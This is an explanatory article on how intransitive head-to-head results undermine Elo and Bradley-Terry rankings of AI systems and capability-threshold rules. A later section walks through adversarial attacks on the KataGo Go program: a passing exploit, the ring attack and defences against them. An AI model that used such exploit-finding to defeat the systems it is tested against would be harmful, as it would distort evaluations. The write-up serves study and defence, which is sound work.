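# Intransitivity in pairwise comparisons of AI capability, and what it means for capability thresholds

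## How head-to-head results become a ranking

A pairwise comparison tests two systems against each other and records which one wins, or which one a judge prefers. The systems may play poker, argue opposite sides of a question, or answer the same request for a person who picks the better answer. Evaluators of artificial intelligence (AI) combine many such results into a ranked list, which readers tend to take as an order of ability.

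Turning head-to-head results into a ranking requires assuming that if A beats B and B beats C, A belongs above C, whether or not A and C have ever met. A relation that carries over like this is called transitive. "Taller than" is transitive because height is a single quantity, but "beats" may not be. Rock beats scissors, scissors beats paper and paper beats rock, so no ordering of the three puts every winner above what it beats. Such a loop is called a cycle, and rock-paper-scissors is the purest example because the loop alone decides who wins.

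Contests between AI systems are noisy. The weaker chess player sometimes wins, and two people who read the same pair of answers may disagree about which is better. Evaluators therefore use win rates, the share of comparisons that one system wins against another, with a tie usually counted as half a win for each side. "A beats B" then means that A's win rate against B is above half, and a cycle occurs when A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

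### Where the comparisons come from

The best-known source of head-to-head results is Arena, a public website that began in 2023 as a research project called Chatbot Arena. A visitor types a request, and the site shows answers from two language models (AI systems that produce text) that it has chosen and labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor then votes by pressing one of four buttons, which *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists as "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026), users had submitted more than 10 million of these comparisons by June 2026, and every major AI laboratory uses the resulting leaderboard. The format has since spread to specialist work. For example, *DSArena* (2026) ranks models by users' choices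 between two data analyses.

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave several reasons why the site uses votes on pairs of answers instead of an exam. Many open-ended requests have no agreed right answer to mark against. A fixed set of questions can leak into the text on which developers train later models. And a crowd of strangers will not apply one marking scheme consistently, but each of them can say which of two answers is better.

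Games also need no answer key, because the rules determine who won. They help with saturation too, which is when most systems score close to 100% on a test and it no longer tells them apart. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, which introduced a tournament platform called Game Arena in August 2025, argued that a game gets harder as the opponent gets better. But perfect play in checkers always ends in a draw, so two flawless players would look identical however many games they played. Game Arena now compares models across ten games, and *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines the results into a single rating per model.

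The judge can also be a language model, which is cheaper than a person and available at any hour. In *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a test of translation between Japanese and English, a model compares each candidate's translations with those of 20 fixed reference systems. Model judges have their own biases, such as tending to favour an answer because of its position in the pair. *Who can we trust?* (2026) corrects for this position bias before computing any scores.

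### One score per system

All of these projects produce a table of win rates, one for each pair of systems, and nearly all of them turn the table into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model in 1952, but *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey, notes that the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had introduced it in 1929. Zermelo called the model's scores *Spielstärken*, or playing strengths.

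The formula is easiest to derive from odds. A win rate of 60% means 60 wins for every 40 losses, which is odds of 1.5. Now suppose that odds multiply along a chain, so that the odds of A against C are the odds of A against B times the odds of B against C. Choose any one system as a yardstick, and let each system's strength be its odds against the yardstick. Call the strengths of A and B *a* and *b*. The odds of A against the yardstick are *a*, the odds of the yardstick against B are 1/*b*, and multiplying the two gives odds of *a*/*b* for A against B. Written as a probability, this is

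P(A beats B) = a / (a + b)

and that is the whole Bradley-Terry model. Statisticians usually work with the logarithms of the strengths, u = ln a and v = ln b, because the formula then depends on a difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u − v))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to every score doesn't change them. The scores therefore have no natural zero. A system's score places it relative to the other systems in the pool, but the score alone doesn't show what the system can do.

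Elo ratings, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for chess players, express the same thing in larger units. The conversion is to take the base-10 logarithm of the strength and multiply by 400. If A leads B by d points,

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one, a 200-point lead means a 76% chance of winning, and a 100-point lead means 64%. The zero point is arbitrary, so each publisher chooses its own. Plomecka and colleagues, for example, set the weakest model in a given snapshot to 0. Gaps near the top of a leaderboard can be modest. In a sample ranking that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* computes from votes released in July 2025, the first model has a rating of 1,124 and the tenth has 1,061. On the Elo scale, that gap predicts that the first model would win 59% of its comparisons with the tenth.

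The strengths are not known beforehand, so software estimates them by finding the scores that make the recorded results most probable. With these scores, each system's predicted wins across all its opponents add up to its actual number of wins, but the predictions for individual pairings may not match the results.

### What the scores predict, and how data can disagree

If system A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. A 60% win rate means odds of 1.5, so the predicted odds of A beating C are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and 2.25 / 3.25 is 69%. In Elo terms, each 60% win rate is a gap of about 70 points, which puts A about 141 points above C. Much of the model's appeal is that this prediction doesn't require any matches between A and C, so an evaluator can rank fifty systems without playing every pairing many times.

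But the 69% is an assumption, and direct matches between A and C can produce a different rate. The table below keeps the two 60% results fixed and varies A's win rate against C. Each row gives the win rates that the best-fitting scores imply if every pair has played equally often.

| Actual win rate, A against C | Fitted, A against B | Fitted, B against C | Fitted, A against C |
|---|---|---|---|
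| 90% | 68% | 68% | 82% |
| 69% | 60% | 60% | 69% |
| 50% | 53% | 53% | 57% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Only the 69% row fits. With 90%, the order A, B, C is still sensible, but the scores understate A's advantage over C and overstate both smaller gaps. With 40% there is a cycle, and all three systems get the same score. Someone who saw only the scores would conclude that the three were evenly matched, although every pairing has a 60–40 favourite. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) points out the same problem in rock-paper-scissors, where all three moves get equal Elo ratings, which predict a 50% chance of winning in matches whose outcome is certain.

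Lanctot and colleagues also give an example without a cycle. A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. Putting ten copies of B into the pool lowers the Elo prediction for A against C to about 63%, although A and C have not changed. The copies of B account for most of the games, so those games largely determine the fit, and the one lopsided pairing has little effect. A system's score can therefore depend on which other systems are in the pool.

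Fifty systems have 1,225 pairings, and each pairing could have any win rate. The Bradley-Terry model has only 49 free parameters, so it cannot reproduce every possible set of win rates, a limitation that Fang and colleagues explain in general form. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, list a probabilistic form of transitivity among the axioms that a ranking model must satisfy (the next section sets out the exact grades of such conditions). Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for win rates is an assumption, and they compute margins of error that remain valid even where it fails. But those margins are for the best-fitting score. A narrow margin means that there were enough votes to estimate that score precisely, but it is not evidence that one score per system describes the pairings well.

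Researchers sometimes use transitivity to test ranking methods. Michigan Engineering's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) reports on a comparison of rating systems in which researchers checked, among other things, that the ranking places A above C whenever A beats B and B beats C. This check is reasonable for data without cycles, but no ranking can pass it when the data contain one.

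Contradictions also show up only if enough matches are run to reveal them, and the usual way to save money is to run fewer. The scheduler that Plomecka and colleagues describe fits a Bradley-Terry model to each game and schedules fewer further matches between two models once the fit gives more than 95% confidence about which is stronger. This saved about 62% of the matches. It is sensible if the aim is a ranking, and the scheduler can resume a pairing if confidence falls. But the pairings with the least direct evidence are then those where the fitted scores already imply a clear winner, so an upset there could go unnoticed for some time.

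### Why the order matters for safety rules

A small misfit in a leaderboard matters more when a rule depends on how capable a model is than when a buyer is choosing a chatbot. A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to what its models can do ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most advanced models). Most of these policies contain capability thresholds, which are stated levels of ability at which a framework or law requires more safeguards or a halt. Amazon's framework, for example, sets thresholds for help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive hacking and automated AI research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the typical form as an if-then commitment, in which the developer takes a stated precaution if a model turns out to have the ability. In 2025, several developers announced that a new model had set off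 an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a review of twelve published policies by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Nine contained capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. Laws such as the European Union's AI Act and California's SB-53 increasingly require developers to have a framework of this kind.

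A threshold can refer to a fixed standard, such as whether a model can carry out a particular attack unaided, and applying it requires no ranking of models. Other rules compare models with one another, sometimes to decide which models the rules cover. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been in wide deployment for at least twelve months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives this definition alongside its own similar one. "Outperforms" is easy to apply when all the results point the same way. But a new model might usually beat one established model, which usually beats a second, which in turn usually beats the new model. A leaderboard will still give each of the three a score, perhaps with very small differences, but it is unclear what a rule means by "more capable" in this case.

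## Degrees of transitivity and how violations are measured

Win rates can depart from the Bradley-Terry model without forming a cycle. Statisticians distinguish several grades of transitivity. To compare them, suppose again that A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, and let A's win rate against C vary.

Weak stochastic transitivity is the least demanding degree ("stochastic" means the condition concerns probabilities). If A wins at least half of its comparisons with B, and B at least half of its comparisons with C, then A must win at least half of its comparisons with C. Winning 55% of them would meet the condition, but winning only 40% would violate it by creating a cycle.

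Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), a paper on models of random choice, also lists a moderate condition, which uses the lower of those two rates instead of the higher. If A beat B 60% of the time and B beat C 70% of the time, A would have to beat C at least 70% of the time under the strong condition, more than 60% under the moderate one, and at least 50% under the weak one.

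The Bradley-Terry model requires more than any of these. It fixes A's win rate against C at 69%, so 75% is too high for the model even though it is strongly transitive. This requirement is called additivity because the log-odds of A against C must equal the log-odds of A against B plus those of B against C. Log-odds are the natural logarithms of the odds, so a 60% win rate has log-odds of 0.41, 50% has 0, and 40% has −0.41.

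### What each grade guarantees

Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, define strong stochastic transitivity to mean that systems can be ordered so that a higher system does at least as well as a lower one against every opponent. If A beats C 75% of the time, A has a better record against C than B has. If A beats C only 55% of the time, A still beats B, but B has the better record against C, so someone who saw only the results against C would rank B above A. Even without a cycle, then, which system is stronger can depend on whether one compares them directly or through a common opponent.

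An evaluator can also infer more under the strong condition than under the moderate or weak one. Shah and colleagues prove that, under the strong condition, one can in principle estimate a whole table of win rates almost as efficiently as under Bradley-Terry, though they suspect that the best method is too slow to compute. Under the moderate or weak condition, the worst-case error is nearly as large as with no assumption at all. Assuming only that there are no cycles therefore helps an evaluator very little in estimating win rates for untested pairings.

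Replacing the logistic function with a different curve does not, in general, make a single score per item sufficient. The same paper gives an example with four cars, in which buyers choose car 1 over car 2 75% of the time and car 3 over car 4 62.5% of the time. If choices depended only on the difference between two scores, the gap between cars 1 and 2 would be larger than the gap between cars 3 and 4. Car 1 would then beat car 3 more often than car 2 beats car 4, but the rates are 87.5% and 100% respectively. The buyers' preferences are plausible. They always take a car that goes at least 10 kilometres further per litre, and otherwise they choose mostly by comfort. The cars manage 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, so fuel economy decides 1 against 4 and 2 against 4, and mostly comfort decides the rest. The choice rates are strongly transitive, but no single score per car can reproduce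 them.

### The cyclic component

Additivity gives a simple check for any three systems A, B and C, which is whether the log-odds that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A sum to zero. Bradley-Terry predicts that they do, because if the systems have scores u, v and w, the three log-odds are u − v, v − w and w − u. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) also states the converse: if the sum is zero for every three systems in the pool, some set of Elo ratings reproduces all the win rates exactly.

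In a cycle where each system beats the next 60% of the time, the sum is 3 × 0.41, or about 1.22. The table below shows the sum for the running example and the results predicted from the scores for the three pairings.

| A against C | Strictest condition met | Sum around the loop | Predicted A–B, B–C, A–C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | Strong | −0.29 | 62%, 62%, 73% |
| 69% | Additive | 0 | 60%, 60%, 69% |
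| 55% | Weak | 0.61 | 55%, 55%, 60% |
| 40% | None (cycle) | 1.22 | 50%, 50%, 50% |

The scores behind the last column are averages. Each system's score is the mean of its log-odds against everyone in the pool, counting zero against itself. In the 55% row, A's score is (0 + 0.41 + 0.20) / 3, or 0.20, while B's is 0 and C's is −0.20. The differences between scores predict win rates of 55%, 55% and 60%. (With equal numbers of games, fitting Bradley-Terry in the usual way gives the same figures to the nearest percentage point.)

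Subtracting the score differences from the log-odds leaves 0.20 in favour of A over B, B over C and C over A, each a third of the loop sum. This remainder is the cyclic component. Balduzzi and colleagues use a theorem from combinatorial Hodge theory, a branch of mathematics that studies flows on networks, to show that any table of log-odds splits in exactly one way into a transitive part, made of differences between scores, and a cyclic part that averages to zero for every system. In the 40% row the transitive part is zero, which is why the three scores are equal. A system that has won every game against an opponent has infinite log-odds, so the calculation needs some adjustment to handle pure rock-paper-scissors.

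Results can have a cyclic component without containing a cycle. The 75% row also has a cyclic component, in the opposite direction, although A ranks first and C last by any standard.

It still affects a leaderboard. *Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proves that whenever the log-odds are not additive, the ratings Elo settles on depend on who plays whom, however many games are played. In the 55% row, even the order of A and B depends on this. If A and C never meet, A's rating ends up 70 Elo points above B's and 141 above C's. If A and B never meet, A's rating is 35 points above C's and B's is 70 above C's, so B ranks above A even though A would still beat B 60% of the time.

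### Ratings with more than one number

One response is to give each system several numbers. Simply scoring several skills and adding them up with fixed weights does not work, because a weighted sum is a single score again. The multidimensional Elo rating that Balduzzi and colleagues propose keeps the ordinary score and adds a pair of numbers for each system (or several pairs). If A has score u and extra numbers (x₁, x₂), and B has score v and extra numbers (y₁, y₂), then

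log-odds of A against B = u − v + (x₁y₂ − x₂y₁)

The bracket changes sign when A and B swap places. If we plot each system's extra numbers as a point on a plane, the bracket is positive when B lies less than half a turn anticlockwise of A around the origin. Three points spaced evenly on a circle centred on the origin therefore each have an advantage over the next. With equal scores and a radius of 0.68, they reproduce the 60-60-60 cycle.

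The paper reports a test of this on eight Go programs: seven versions of DeepMind's AlphaGo and a rival called Zen. Three of them formed a cycle: an AlphaGo version built on a value network (which evaluates positions), another built on a policy network (which suggests moves), and Zen.

| Pairing | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
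| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value version | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings, and the extended rating gets all three right. We would expect some improvement, since the extended rating uses three numbers for each of eight programs to describe only 28 pairings. It still includes the ordinary score but no longer ranks the programs, because a program with a higher score does not necessarily beat one with a lower score.

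Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2023), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, use two numbers per player in a different way. When a table is transitive, these numbers can naturally be read as strength and consistency. The log-odds of one player beating another are the difference in their strengths multiplied by both players' consistencies, so a more consistent player is more likely to beat weaker opponents and to lose to stronger ones.

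They motivate this with a family of tables that Elo ranks wrongly even though they contain no cycle. For example, suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, and B beats C 90% of the time. If each pair plays 100 games, A wins 110 in total and B wins 135. In a complete round robin, Elo ratings follow the order of total wins, so B's many wins over C put it above A.

None of these decompositions reliably shows whether a table contains a cycle. Vadori and Savani (2023), in *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating*, construct a table with no cycles that the method of Bertrand and colleagues splits into cyclic parts only, though they describe such cases as rare. They also show that the transitive part of multidimensional Elo may not preserve the true order. These methods can fail because they fit the size of every win rate, while a cycle depends only on whether each win rate is above or below 50%.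 Vadori and Savani instead compress the win rates before computing Elo ratings, so that a 55% win rate counts for nearly as much as a 90% one. With enough compression, the ratings recover the correct order of any table without cycles or ties.

### How far real contests depart from additivity

"On the Limitations of Elo: Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive", by Bertrand and colleagues, makes a broad claim for which the evidence is mixed. They analysed 4.7 million online chess games between strong players and 1.7 million tournament games of StarCraft II, a strategy video game. For chess, the main component of the table was fully transitive once they kept only pairs of players with more than 80 games between them. It was less clearly transitive with fewer games per pair, which suggests that some of the apparent intransitivity was noise. StarCraft looked less transitive than chess even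 among pairs with more than 200 games. I read this as evidence that the largest pattern in both games is a ranking by strength, which is a weaker claim than that no three players form a cycle.

The "not additive" half has firmer support. *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (Tang, Wang and Jin, 2025) tested whether the Bradley-Terry model could have produced eight sets of real results, including chess, tennis, Go and Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. The test rejected Bradley-Terry for all eight. If Bradley-Terry were correct, a misfit as large as the one for the language models would arise by chance about once in a thousand times.

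Yet Elo predicted the next result about as well as richer methods, and often better. On the Chatbot Arena votes, its average logarithmic error was 0.661, compared with 0.662 for a method that used each pair's own record. Lower is better, and coin-flipping scores 0.693. Tang and colleagues attribute Elo's success mainly to sparse data. A method with a separate number for every pair needs many games to estimate those numbers well. So a significant departure from Bradley-Terry can make little difference to predictions, and it can occur without any cycle.

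Hamilton and colleagues propose a single figure for how much the departure matters. They take the size of each component as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and compute

(1 + size of the cyclic component) / (1 + size of the transitive component)

A result above 1 counts as "effectively intransitive", and a result below 1 as predominantly transitive. The 60-60-60 cycle scores 1.99, and the example with 55% for A against C scores 0.88. In simulated rock-paper-scissors between three players with different habits, the estimate took more than 1,000 games per pair to settle, but it gave a rough indication much sooner.

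The figure is a useful summary of how badly single scores misdescribe the whole table, but it does not detect cycles. If A's win rate against C is 51% in the running example, there is no cycle and the measure is 1.08. A lopsided cycle, in which A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 55% of the time and C beats A 55% of the time, scores only 0.94. To find out whether a particular cycle exists, a reader has to look at the three win rates.

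### Cycles without strategy

Rock-paper-scissors suggests that cycles come from strategy, with each move countering another. They can also arise when nobody adapts to anybody. Take three dice, each with three equally likely numbers:

- A has 2, 4 and 9.
- B has 1, 6 and 8.
- C has 3, 5 and 7.

Each die averages 5. Rolling A against B gives nine equally likely combinations. A's 9 beats all three of B's numbers, and A's 2 and 4 each beat only B's 1, so A wins five times in nine. B beats C, and C beats A, at the same rate of five in nine.

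The same could happen with answers from language models. Suppose a judge grades every answer and always prefers the higher grade, so any set of individual answers has a clear order. The models can still form a cycle if their grades are spread differently, for example if one is usually mediocre and occasionally brilliant while another is steadily decent. This is because one model beats another by getting the higher grade more often than not, regardless of the margin.

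The strength of such a cycle is limited. In any one set of three grades, at most two of "A above B", "B above C" and "C above A" can be true, so the three win rates cannot add up to more than 200%. If the grades are independent, as with dice, the three rates cannot all exceed about 62%. The win rates in the Go cycle above add up to 230%. Taken at face value, that cycle cannot come from variable performance on one scale, so it must depend at least partly on how particular programs play against each other.

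Mathematicians have known about this effect since Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybuła described it in 1959. In *Intransitive Dice* (2013), Conrey, Gabbard and colleagues listed all 32 six-sided dice whose faces run from 1 to 6 and add up to 21, as on an ordinary die. Among the 4,417 ordered triples in which A beats B and B beats C, A beats C in 1,756, C beats A in 1,731, and the two tie in the rest, so the first two results are almost no help in predicting the third. They conjectured that the share of random triples that form a cycle approaches a quarter as the number of sides grows. *The probability that a random triple of dice is transitive* (2022) proves a result of this kind for a natural model of random dice, and *Intransitive dice tournament is not quasirandom* (2020) describes the corresponding result for dice whose faces can take any value between 0 and 1.

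These results depend on the dice having equal averages. When Conrey and colleagues dropped that restriction, only three of 1,000 random triples of 50-sided dice were cyclic. This suggests looking for cycles mainly among AI systems of similar average quality, since a clear difference in average quality usually determines the order.

### False cycles and proper tests

Noise is most likely to produce false cycles among closely matched systems. If three systems are exactly equal, each pairing still produces a nominal winner, leaving aside exact ties. Two of the eight equally likely patterns of winners are cycles, so three equal systems appear cyclic a quarter of the time. Twenty equal systems contain 1,140 sets of three, and about 285 of those would look like cycles.

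Small real differences in strength do little to prevent false cycles unless each pair plays many games. Suppose A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time and A beats C 54% of the time, which fits Bradley-Terry almost perfectly. With 100 games per pair, a false cycle appears about 18% of the time if a coin toss settles exact 50–50 splits, and about 14% of the time if those splits count as no cycle. The chance falls to about 1.5% with 1,000 games per pair, and to around one in a billion with 10,000.

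It is just as easy to miss a real cycle. If the three systems form a cycle in which each beats the next 52% of the time, 100 games per pair will show a cycle in only 32% of cases, hardly more often than for three equal systems.

The loop sum is noisy too, with a standard error of about 0.35 when each pair plays 100 games and win rates are near 60%. A sum of 1.22 would be good evidence against additivity, but a sum of 0.61 would not be conclusive. A cycle is harder to establish, because each of the three systems must beat the next more than half the time. If the three systems were chosen in advance, it is enough for each win rate to pass its own test against 50%. If they were picked from a leaderboard because they looked cyclic, the tests must be stricter to allow for all the other triples that could have looked cyclic by chance.

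Most tests start from the assumption that there are no cycles and look for evidence against it. In *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, Toyoda (2026) points out that such a test may find no evidence because there are too few data, so a null result is not evidence that the systems are transitive. Toyoda instead starts from the assumption that weak transitivity fails somewhere and tests whether the data rule this out.

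One test for transitivity takes each set of three systems and measures how strongly the results contradict a cycle in each direction. To confirm transitivity with a 5% error rate, the smallest of these figures across all the triples must exceed 4.23. If, over 100 games per pair, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% and A beats C 69%, the smallest figure is about 8 and the test confirms transitivity. If A beats C only 55% of the time, the figure is 1, and it would take about 423 games per pair at the same win rates to pass. With win rates of 52%, 52% and 54%, it would take about 1,300. The 5% error rate holds for any number of systems once there are enough games per pair, but adding systems makes the test harder to pass because a single doubtful triple is enough to fail it.

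Anyone who reports a cycle, or the absence of cycles, should give the number of games for each pairing as well as the total, the test's starting assumption and error rate, and the number of triples it covered. A negative result also needs the test's power, meaning the chance that it would have found a cycle of a given size. The report should state how draws were counted and whether the games were independent, since a thousand games from a few openings, or a thousand votes on near-identical requests, carry less information than a thousand independent ones. Bootstrap resampling, which the next section describes for Game Arena, can show how fragile an observed cycle is, but if the data contain a false cycle, the resamples will tend to reproduce it.

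Violations are also harder to measure on leaderboards because some pairs are compared far more often than others. Toyoda assumes that every pair has played equally often and leaves uneven or missing pairings to future work. Tang and colleagues note that in most real datasets, the majority of pairs have never played each other. If A beats B and B beats C but A and C have never played, no statistical method can determine whether the three form a cycle without assuming something about the missing result.

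## Cycles among game-playing agents

The clearest known cycle involving a strong AI system comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, a free Go program, normally plays better than any human. In 2022, researchers trained a second program that beats KataGo in almost every game but loses to novices, whom KataGo would easily beat. That result and most of the related theory date from 2019 to 2024 and concern programs built for a single game. More recent evidence comes from tournaments between language models, where a test on 31,472 games found no cycle.

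### A program that beats KataGo and loses to novices

KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning. It also searches ahead before each move, and Go programmers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines. Wang, Gleave and colleagues estimated in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits per move.

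KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues instead trained their program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, so the attack requires a working copy of the program but no access to the network's weights. Because the adversary would have learned little from losing every game, the researchers started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to later versions and deeper search as its win rate rose.

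A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary exploited this by getting KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of a rematch.

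Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced an adversary with a different method. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures the whole ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. The researchers call this the cyclic attack because of the shape of the stones. "Ring attack" is a safer name here, since the shape is unrelated to cycles of who beats whom.

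The table gives the second adversary's results against the unpatched KataGo.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. In five positions from games it had lost, KataGo didn't find the saving move even with a billion visits.

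The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it with both colours, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The adversary also played the public for a month on KGS, an online Go server, and after more than 2,300 games its rank was about 17 kyu, a novice's rank. We can very safely infer that KataGo would beat novices without testing it against them, because it had beaten ELF OpenGo, a program that won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. This inference itself relies on transitivity.

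These three results form a cycle in which every win is lopsided. As the dice example showed, variable performance on a single scale cannot produce a cycle whose three win rates total more than 200%. If the adversary beats KataGo 97% of the time and the other two rates are each at least 90%, the total is at least 277%. The cycle must therefore come from a specific weakness in KataGo. Wang and colleagues would have hesitated to call a program an attack if it beat KataGo by playing better Go, so they looked for an adversary that beats KataGo but loses to some third player that KataGo beats.

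There is probably also a cycle made up only of programs. The final adversary did well against a version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training, but poorly against a much earlier version, which the latest KataGo should easily beat.

A rating based on ordinary games would place the adversary among novices and predict that it essentially never beats KataGo. The same error can occur with human players. A Go expert on the team learned the ring attack from the adversary's game records and used it, without computer help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on KGS. The expert also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone.

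### Attempts to make Go programs robust

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. By May 2023 the original adversary won about 6% of games against the retrained network with a single visit per move, and none of 50 games at 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the new network. The updated adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, still using a ring but in a slightly different way.

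In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more systematically. The first was KataGo's own method of training on selected positions, and the program had by then received over twice as much of this training as before. The second was nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The third replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The researchers then trained new adversaries against each defended program.

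| Defended program | Visits per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Selected positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Selected positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The two results for the nine-round defender come from different adversaries. The one that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, while the final attacker from the nine rounds still won 42% at 65,536. The defences therefore made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the adversary in the first row won only 27% of games when KataGo had 65,536 visits.

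All five results come from ring attacks. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because of a rule against repeating a position. An adversary exploiting it won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, after 6% as much training as KataGo.

The nine-round experiment shows how a program can look robust within a fixed pool of opponents. With at least 16 visits per move, each new defender usually beat every earlier attacker, and the final attacker beat every defender. Both sides kept their ability to beat earlier opponents, so the results did not form a cycle. Yet an attacker trained separately, with less than 5% of the final defender's computing power, found another variation that worked.

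KataGo's developer gave a plausible reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*. Rings can differ in size, interior space, the condition of the surrounding groups and many other respects, so the number of possible situations is enormous, and an adversary needs to find only one that the program misjudges. Self-play gives a program plenty of practice with ordinary fights between groups but rarely produces rings, and what it learns from those fights does not carry over to rings well enough.

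The former world champion Ke Jie said in an August 2026 livestream that people can beat the best Go programs by "playing dumb", even after giving them nine stones, according to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026). His remark agrees with the earlier experiments, though it is not a match result.

The best result from normal play is Shin Jin-seo's 2–1 win over KataGo in July 2026, reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). Shin, the world's top-ranked player, lost the first game badly and won the second with two handicap stones. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) puts the value of that head start at about 17 points and notes that KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns. So the strongest human took two stones and had a close match, while a much weaker player who knew the ring attack gave KataGo nine stones and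 won. The KataGo versions and conditions differed, but it is hard to see what single rating could describe both results.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the ring weakness, since changing the network's design did not remove it. Self-play is attractive because the opponent improves along with the learner, but beating the latest opponent is not always progress.

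Suppose a program learns rock-paper-scissors by playing only its most recent version. If version 1 favours rock, version 2 learns to favour paper, version 3 scissors and version 4 rock again. Suppose also that each version beats the one before it 60% of the time, which corresponds to a gain of about 70 Elo points. Version 10 plays the same way as version 1, but adding up the gains rates it 634 points higher. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one would wrongly conclude that the program was steadily improving.

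One remedy is to keep the old versions as opponents. Once the pool contains equal numbers of rock, paper and scissors players, favouring any one move gains nothing on average, so the learner has no reason to keep switching. Idealised versions of this process provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, which in a two-player game of pure competition is a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In rock-paper-scissors, this strategy is to play each move a third of the time. The proof does not cover real training runs, which use imperfect learners and sample only a tiny fraction of possible games.

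DeepMind used a more elaborate version of this remedy for AlphaStar, its 2019 program for the strategy game StarCraft II. Bertrand and colleagues cite the AlphaStar team's finding that plain self-play was "more forgetful" in StarCraft, meaning that a new version could lose to strategies that an older version had learned to handle. The team therefore trained its agents in a league that kept frozen copies of past players. The main agents played current and past members of the league, and faced the opponents they found hardest more often. Other agents, called exploiters, were trained to find weaknesses rather than to play well overall. Some trained only to beat the current main agents, and others looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. When an exploiter found a weakness, the main agents had to learn to defend it.

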